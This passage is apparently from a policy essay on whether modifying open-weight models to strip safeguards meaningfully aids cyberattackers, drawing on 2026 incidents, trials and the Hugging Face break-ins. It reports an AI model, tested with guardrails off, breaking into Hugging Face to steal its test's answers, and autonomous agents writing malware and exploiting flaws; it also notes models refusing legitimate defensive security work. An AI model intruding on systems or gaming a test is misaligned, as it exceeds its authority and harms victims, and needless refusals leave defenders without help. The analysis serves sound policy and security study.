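Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the Hugging Face intrusion began by accident, when OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability with its guardrails turned off and the model broke in to steal the test's answers. The incident shows what a very capable model can do without its usual safeguards, but not how much an attacker gains by editing an open-weight one. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the attacking agent in the November case tested its malicious code on its own machine and leaked its own keys, which is how researchers learned that it ran on GPT-5.4.

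Reported incidents probably underrepresent careful attackers who run modified models on private hardware, though nobody knows by how much. Investigators identified the models in these cases because a developer came forward or an attacker left records behind. An attacker who runs a model privately has no account with an AI company, and the victim sees only the commands that reach its network.

Identifying the models used in attacks more reliably would still not show how much modification helps attackers. That requires comparing an attack using a modified model with the same attack using the original, and none of these accounts does so. In one case that Loui describes, an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a SQL injection flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina in 90 minutes. If investigators had found that the model was an edited copy, they could have given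 the original the same instructions on a replica of the target. If the original had refused or repeatedly failed, that would have been good evidence that the modification mattered.

Counts of attack software are also an uncertain guide to real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch found automated hacking frameworks on 8,105 computers. These frameworks began as legitimate testing tools and can run with open or closed models.

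### Policy without a measured effect

Without direct measurements, policymakers can plan for the worst plausible modification or require evidence that a modified model adds harm beyond existing tools. One reason to plan ahead is that trial results can be out of date by the time they are published. RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, but agents available in April could already solve the challenges that its participants had failed to solve. A government that waited for the trial would have received fairly reassuring results about models that attackers could already replace with better ones.

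Comparing each new model only with existing tools can also hide a cumulative effect. If each of ten successive releases adds three percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each looks almost harmless compared with the one before it, but together they add 30 points.

Planning for the worst case could justify restricting almost any capable model, because someone can always imagine better training or a better scaffold. The approach is more useful when testers specify the attacker's budget and skills and then try to do what that attacker would do, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

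Requiring evidence of added harm avoids crediting a restriction with preventing attacks that would have succeeded anyway. Suppose 90 out of 100 attackers could succeed with an original model and 95 with a modified copy. If a government removed every modified copy but left the original available, it would stop five attackers, not 95. Better security works whether or not an attacker has modified the model. Uren argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and more into securing computer systems, and the NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

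Restrictions also affect defenders, as when closed models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to its report *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Willison sees the case as strong evidence that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a related argument in a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but the problem they describe is real.

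A defender's gain from removing refusals also depends on the best alternative. The unmodified GLM-5.2 carried out exploit work in CAISI's tests, so defenders may often need an open-weight model but not a modified one. Modification helps more when the original model refuses legitimate work, such as the requests for help securing systems that models often refused in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Fewer refusals also mean fewer interruptions during an incident, when defenders have little time.

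Planning for the worst makes most sense before a developer releases weights, because release is permanent and allows every later modification. Evidence of added harm matters more when a repository decides whether to remove one modified copy while the original stays online. Hugging Face's rules ban models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and in early October it removed a model explicitly marketed for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found others with similar marketing still available. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, says in the same article that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing ready-made copies to everyone is a different matter. How much difference distribution makes depends on how many attackers could not or would not remove the safeguards themselves, and on whether the original model would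 have refused their requests. Marketing is a poor guide to either, because an uploader can reword the description without changing the model.
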